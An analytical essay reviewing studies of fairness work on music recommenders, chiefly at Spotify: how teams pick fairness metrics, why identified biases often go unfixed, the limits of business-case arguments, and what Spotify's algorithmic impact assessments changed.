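Holstein and colleagues distinguish between being recommended once and gaining a lifelong fan. That difference matters to musicians, but even complete data on streams would not show it. A monthly dashboard could show two groups of artists receiving equal numbers of recommended streams when only one group was building an audience.

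The presenters say that tools teams can use by themselves are useful, but that tools for the whole organisation are better for tracking concrete impact, though they take a lot of hidden work. They also recommend drawing on people who can notice what the data lacks, such as music editors and employee groups. In 2022, Spotify's *Lessons Learned from Algorithmic Impact Assessments in Practice* listed better data for tracking the company's impact among the results of its internal reviews, but gave no figures. Outsiders can check little of this. A research review published by the UK government found very little public research that examined in any depth how music recommenders are designed and run.

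### Choosing a metric means choosing an explanation

Researchers have proposed many metrics for fairness in recommendation. Beattie, Taber and Cramer warned in *Challenges in Translating Research to Practice for Evaluating Fairness and Bias* (2022) that practitioners, who are often not experts in fairness, may pick a metric that is poorly suited to their product.

A year later, in *Scoping fairness objectives and identifying fairness metrics for recommender systems*, Smith, Beattie and Cramer (2023) gathered metrics from 24 papers and arranged them in a decision tree to help with the choice. A team answers questions about its aims, such as whether it is worried about listeners or artists, and the answers lead it to a suitable family of metrics. They then watched 15 practitioners at Spotify use the tree.

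Smith recounts in the dissertation that the decision tree often didn't lead to a single correct metric. One participant wanted to know whether the service under-represented little-known artists. The tree offered a comparison with either a target share or another group of artists, and both seemed equally appropriate. Other participants couldn't decide whether a worry about national stereotypes concerned listeners or artists.

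Participants' confidence in a decision didn't show that they had chosen well, either. Four participants said that one of the easiest decisions was whether to measure fairness for groups or for individuals, and all four chose the option that fitted their own problem less well. One of them chose individual fairness even though they wanted to compare artists from different countries, which is a comparison of groups.

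The metrics in the tree also rest on different assumptions about taste. Some require recommendations to match a listener's previous interests, while others require equal exposure for different groups of artists. If 20% of a listener's past plays are by women, a recommender that gives women 20% of the places meets the first requirement but fails a test of equal exposure for women and men. Using the first metric assumes that the 20% reflects the listener's taste, while using the second assumes that the service should not carry it forward, perhaps because the listener rarely had the chance to hear women. Neither metric provides evidence about whether the 20% reflects taste or a lack of exposure.

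A team can at least find out how much depends on the choice by calculating both metrics and checking where the results differ. In practice, people may choose the metric they know. One participant in the study followed the most familiar branches of the tree to a metric based on "utility", a word the business already used, because it would be easier to get a product manager's support. Smith has some sympathy with this, since a correct metric that nobody understands is unlikely to change a decision, but adds that a team that takes the easy option should be clear about what it is giving up.

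## Why do biases that a company has found go unfixed?

A team that has found and measured a bias still has to spend time fixing it, and some teams never try. The survey of 267 practitioners mentioned earlier, from *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2019), gives a rough idea of how many. The researchers ran it to check what they had heard in interviews with 35 people from 25 product teams. About 31% of respondents said that their team had found a potential fairness problem, but only 21% said that it had tried to address one. Some of the gap may come from people who abandoned the survey, or from potential problems that turned out not to be real. But the researchers had looked for interviewees on teams whose products had already had bad press, and they suspect that these people were unusually motivated, so most teams may well do less.

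Springer and colleagues had already described three obstacles from inside a company: a full roadmap, a habit of shipping small first versions, and shortcuts left over from the company's early days. They proposed an answer to each.

### Competing with the roadmap

An engineering team usually works from a roadmap, a plan of what it will deliver over the coming months. Maintaining old systems and launching new features take up much of the team's energy, so work on bias has to displace something already scheduled. That is hard to justify because, as Springer and colleagues note in the symposium version, it may be unclear how to assess what the work would achieve. A manager choosing between a feature that should raise listening by 1% and a bias project with no estimated benefit will usually choose the feature. Changing a live product can also seem too risky, even if the team knows it built the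 product from imperfect data.

Only 21% of survey respondents said their team prioritised fairness "a lot" or "a great deal", while 36% said "not at all". Most of the interviewees told Holstein and colleagues that their companies didn't generally reward work on fairness, and they often did it in their own time. They also feared that changes would cause new problems. One developer said that even when a change improved the numbers, some users noticed that the product had got worse for them.

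Holstein's team and the Spotify researchers later ran a tutorial together, so this evidence isn't fully independent of the 2018 argument. Yan and colleagues at Cornell provide a separate check. In 2022 they interviewed 11 people from seven companies, each of whom was explicitly required to investigate bias. Nine spent roughly 5% of their time on it, or about two hours in a 40-hour week, and the other two spent up to 10%. The interviewees worried mainly about keeping their systems running, and considered a fairness problem less urgent than an outage.

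Lack of time is only part of the explanation. Seven of the 11 said that more time would help but were neutral about investing it, and only two thought they should spend much more. One said that the harm done by a platform they had worked on was "not so 'bad'". An engineer who thinks this isn't held back by the roadmap, and some free time might not change much.

Springer and colleagues advise people to present bias work as a way to improve quality and performance across markets, which they think is more compelling than "unspecified appeals" to the importance of bias. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed someone who did this. She picked up the product teams' jargon, rarely said "fairness" or "ethics", and offered to help make a better product, since in her experience everyone could support that. Most of the 25 people in the study worked, or had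 worked, on AI ethics in technology companies. They generally found product teams agreeable, but met resistance when a recommendation threatened a launch date.

### A small fix that stays small

Many software companies first release a minimum viable product, the smallest version they can ship, and then improve it in steps. Springer and colleagues suggest that bias work should follow the same pattern, beginning with a minimal solution for a narrow case. The aliases in the voice study are one such solution.

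Cramer et al. warn that a company may accept the first version as the final one. They want "a path of iteration" towards something better, but don't say what would keep a team on it. The incentives mostly favor stopping. Suppose a voice app fails 1,000 requests a day, half of them for 50 popular tracks and half for 10,000 obscure ones. Adding an alias for a popular track prevents ten failures a day, while adding one for an obscure track prevents one failure every twenty days. After a first release that covers the popular tracks, the number of failures has halved, the complaints have died down, and each further hour of work prevents far fewer failures. The company will probably give the remaining work's place on the roadmap to something else. A team that is serious about improving on the first version should get a date for that work before the release.

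Holstein and colleagues found teams that preferred small fixes, which practitioners called "band-aid" solutions, because they were less likely to cause side effects. Some teams blocked particular outputs, which sometimes harmed another group of users. In a more successful case, a system for captioning images kept labelling female doctors as nurses. The team traced the error to imbalances in its training data, but resolved it by replacing both labels with "healthcare professional". This removed the insult with little effort, but it also removed most of the pressure to repair the data, and the imbalances may have caused other errors that nobody had complained about.

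Later steps also depend on people remembering the earlier ones. Springer and colleagues recommend that companies document their datasets so that other teams can understand them. Yan and colleagues found that companies had no tradition of documenting work on bias the way they document code. About half of their interviewees had trouble reusing metrics that colleagues had built, because they could find the code but not the reasons for it. Staff also move around, which makes long-term improvement hard to plan. An intern told Ali and colleagues that his team had three bosses in three months, and that he couldn't access knowledge that would have kept him from repeating old projects.

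### Shortcuts from the early days

Technical debt is the extra work a team faces later because it took shortcuts when it first built a system. Springer and colleagues argue that bias can be technical debt. A young company has few users and little data, and selling worldwide seems impossibly distant. In the symposium version, they give the example of developers who train a model on their own data because they have no one else's, so the model reflects their tastes.

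A company may not notice this debt while its product is succeeding. Suppose six developers who like indie rock build a music recommender from their own listening. The app works best for people like them, so those people stay, and their plays become the next training data. By the time the company expands abroad, the model performs well for most of its millions of users. It performs badly for people in the new market, but a dozen other systems may already depend on it.

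*Assessing and Addressing Algorithmic Bias in Practice* proposes a change of culture. It says that diversity in hiring becomes more important as a company grows, and that education should encourage engineers to design for a global audience from the outset. This may prevent new debt but does little about existing debt. Holstein and colleagues say in their tutorial that deciding well from the start is easier than fixing things, but concede that "you'll likely join an existing org, with existing systems". A new employee may see at once that the recommender is bad at *sertanejo* and still have no authority over the dataset behind it.

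Diverse hiring can also put the burden of dealing with bias on the people it brings in. Many of Ali's interviewees said that colleagues from marginalised backgrounds were more likely to feel pressure to speak up about harm, and speaking up was risky because it could delay a launch. One developer interviewed about image captioning pointed out that nobody is an expert in every type of bias, especially across cultures. Changing hiring is still sensible, but if a company changes nothing else, it leaves its newest staff to fix problems that others created.

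### Product teams and outside experts

Springer and colleagues want the data scientists and engineers inside each product team to do most of the work on bias, because outsiders will struggle to foresee the side effects of a fix. Spotify made a similar point in 2022, saying that there is no single "Spotify algorithm", so changing one system may not have the intended effect. For instance, if a team adds more Brazilian tracks to the data behind its recommender, a later model may still filter them out.

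Outsiders also have trouble getting companies to act. Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of auditors said that they had made recommendations that went unimplemented. (This doesn't mean that companies ignored 80% of the recommendations, since one would be enough for an auditor to say yes.)

The argument about side effects concerns who can repair a bias, but teams often know about a bias and don't repair it. Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019), in *Owning Ethics*, go further and say that companies don't address biases that their own research has identified until somebody challenges them in public. Their only example is an outside test of commercial face-analysis software, which is poor evidence of what the companies already knew. The general idea is still plausible, because bad publicity gives a manager a reason to prioritize a repair, and an outsider can create that publicity without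 understanding the system.

Face analysis is also the best-known case of an outside audit that worked. Amazon and Microsoft released updated software after public audits of how accurately it classified people's gender. *Saving Face* (2020) reports that the gaps between groups in both companies' software were smallest on gender classification, which suggests that companies may improve only what auditors test. Auditing a recommender is probably harder. Anyone can send a thousand photographs to a face-analysis service and count the errors, but a streaming service gives each listener different recommendations, based on a history that outsiders can't see.

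According to both the tutorial and Spotify's 2022 account, evaluation needs outside perspectives as well as internal ones. The claim that product teams should choose and make the repairs holds up well. It is much less clear that they will do so without outside pressure, and the 2018 pieces offer no evidence that they will.

### Who loses under the business argument?

In *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf and colleagues also object to the kind of argument that Springer and colleagues recommend, though they don't discuss the Spotify work. They interviewed 17 people, most of whom had formal responsibility for ethics at technology companies, and drew on their own fieldwork. One senior leader told them that an ethics process has to add value because, if it is just a roadblock, "people literally won't do it, because they don't have to". They conclude that people in these jobs often limit themselves to changes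 that the market will allow, and so leave the company's basic priorities alone. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021) makes the same case, but it relies on quotations from *Owning Ethics*, so it adds little independent evidence.

The business argument for fixing bias is strongest in the voice study. A listener who can't find a track is annoyed and the artist loses a play, so fixing the problem helps the listener, the artist and the company.

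The product-quality argument is much less useful when a bias only affects how plays are divided among artists. Suppose women get 20 of every 100 recommended plays, and the team decides that 30 would be fair. If listeners enjoy the new tracks as much as the ones they replace, total listening stays the same and the company earns nothing from the change. Product quality then gives the team no reason to make the change, and it becomes a reason against it if listening falls by even half a percent.

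It can also fail small groups of listeners. Say that repairing search in one language costs $200,000, and each subscriber pays $100 a year. If 500,000 subscribers speak the language, the repair pays for itself within a year by keeping 0.4% of them from leaving. If only 5,000 speak it, the repair has to keep 40%, even though search is just as broken for each of them.

The best reply is that a team needs the business argument only to get time for work on bias, not to decide how to spend that time. Metcalf and colleagues themselves accept that using familiar methods is partly sensible, because it brings in the engineers and managers whose help the work requires. Springer and colleagues never proposed ranking biases by revenue alone. By 2019 the tutorial included four arguments for different audiences: a better product, responsibility, the law, and competition, though the slide on responsibility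 also lists "PR" beside it. Another slide includes the point that not everything should be built, which is hard to derive from a growth target.

I'd expect this reply to work less well once the project is under way, because companies tend to judge projects by what they promised.

An intern at a company that made its money from engagement described this problem to Ali and colleagues. His job was to find evidence that the company would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature alone than by slowing it down, and he never saw strong enough evidence. A team that gets time to work on bias by promising a better product may face the same test, and a fairer split of plays between artists would fail it. To fix biases like that, the company needs someone to give it another reason to act, or its leaders have to decide to bear the cost.

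### What impact assessments changed at Spotify

In 2021 Spotify tried to make room for this work by requiring algorithmic impact assessments, structured reviews in which a team records what harm its system might do and what it plans to do about it. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments at Scale* (Ashar, Ginena and colleagues, 2024) analysed 107 of them, along with eight interviews with engineers, product leaders and the staff who guided teams through the process. The paper doesn't name the audio-streaming platform it studied, but the results it lists match those in Spotify's 2022 account almost word for word. Cramer and the other authors were studying their own employer's process, so they had some reason to judge it favourably.

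With help from a trained representative, each team answered more than two dozen questions, such as whether it had measured unequal outcomes, what the realistic worst case was, and what prevented it from testing the system. The representatives then turned the answers into roadmaps. Some problems were very specific. For example, one model automatically made compilations of an artist's work, but only for artists with a minimum number of tracks, so newer artists could miss out.

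Ashar and colleagues sort the difficulties that teams reported into three groups:

- **Technical and methods:** teams didn't know how to evaluate fairness, or what threshold should prompt them to act.
- **Infrastructure and operations:** teams had inherited old systems that they barely understood, lacked data for tests, and couldn't easily get the teams that supplied their data to prioritise a problem.
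- **Resourcing and prioritisation:** teams lacked time and engineers, and struggled to put problems they had found themselves ahead of other commitments until the work became a priority for the whole organisation.

The last two groups closely resemble the technical debt and crowded roadmaps described in the 2018 paper, even though this company by then had a central policy, training and staff for addressing bias.

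According to the authors, the assessments led to formal projects that improved recommendations and search, and to better data for tracking the platform's impact. They say the assessments also helped teams use less data, add safeguards against unintended amplification, and deal with dangerous or deceptive content. The paper gives no figures for any of this, so a reader can't tell how many of the 107 assessments changed a product, or whether any group of listeners or artists got a better service. The authors admit that assessments don't always produce momentum, solutions or visible effects.

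They also report that staff who felt they had to complete an assessment because "it's the right thing to do" were not always motivated to do it, especially if it looked like overhead. Specific, achievable tasks and recognition from leaders helped. Cramer and colleagues also recommend including the work in goals and performance reviews. This comes from a handful of interviews at one company, but it fits with what Yan and colleagues heard elsewhere. One engineer in their study called removing bias "the right thing to do" and hoped to spare their children from discrimination. Several others found the work important, but nearly all of them still spent about 5% of their time on it, so moral conviction may make people willing to do the work without giving them time for it.

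### Why teams obey the lawyers

The engineers in Yan's study treated legal staff very differently from fairness staff. When the legal team refused a request for data, one engineer said, it was "a clear No", and engineers understood the risks behind it. Every company also had a fairness team, but most of the engineers could choose whether to act on its feedback. Although they respected the team's expertise, its advice often arrived after they had built the model and sometimes referred to an earlier version. One engineer agreed with some of the feedback but had no idea how to follow it.

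Legal review doesn't necessarily make a product fairer. The lawyers mostly raised concerns about privacy and human rights, and seven of the 11 engineers said they had no access to sensitive information such as race or gender. This lack of access protects users but makes it harder to check whether a recommender treats women and men equally.

Several engineers wanted fairness guidelines as clear as the legal ones. When Ali's interviewees showed engineers tools for comparing groups, the engineers likewise asked whether the target was 80% or 85%. A company could write such a rule, for example that no group's search failure rate may exceed another's by more than two percentage points. Engineers would find it as easy to follow as a privacy rule, but somebody would first have to choose the groups and justify the two-point limit.
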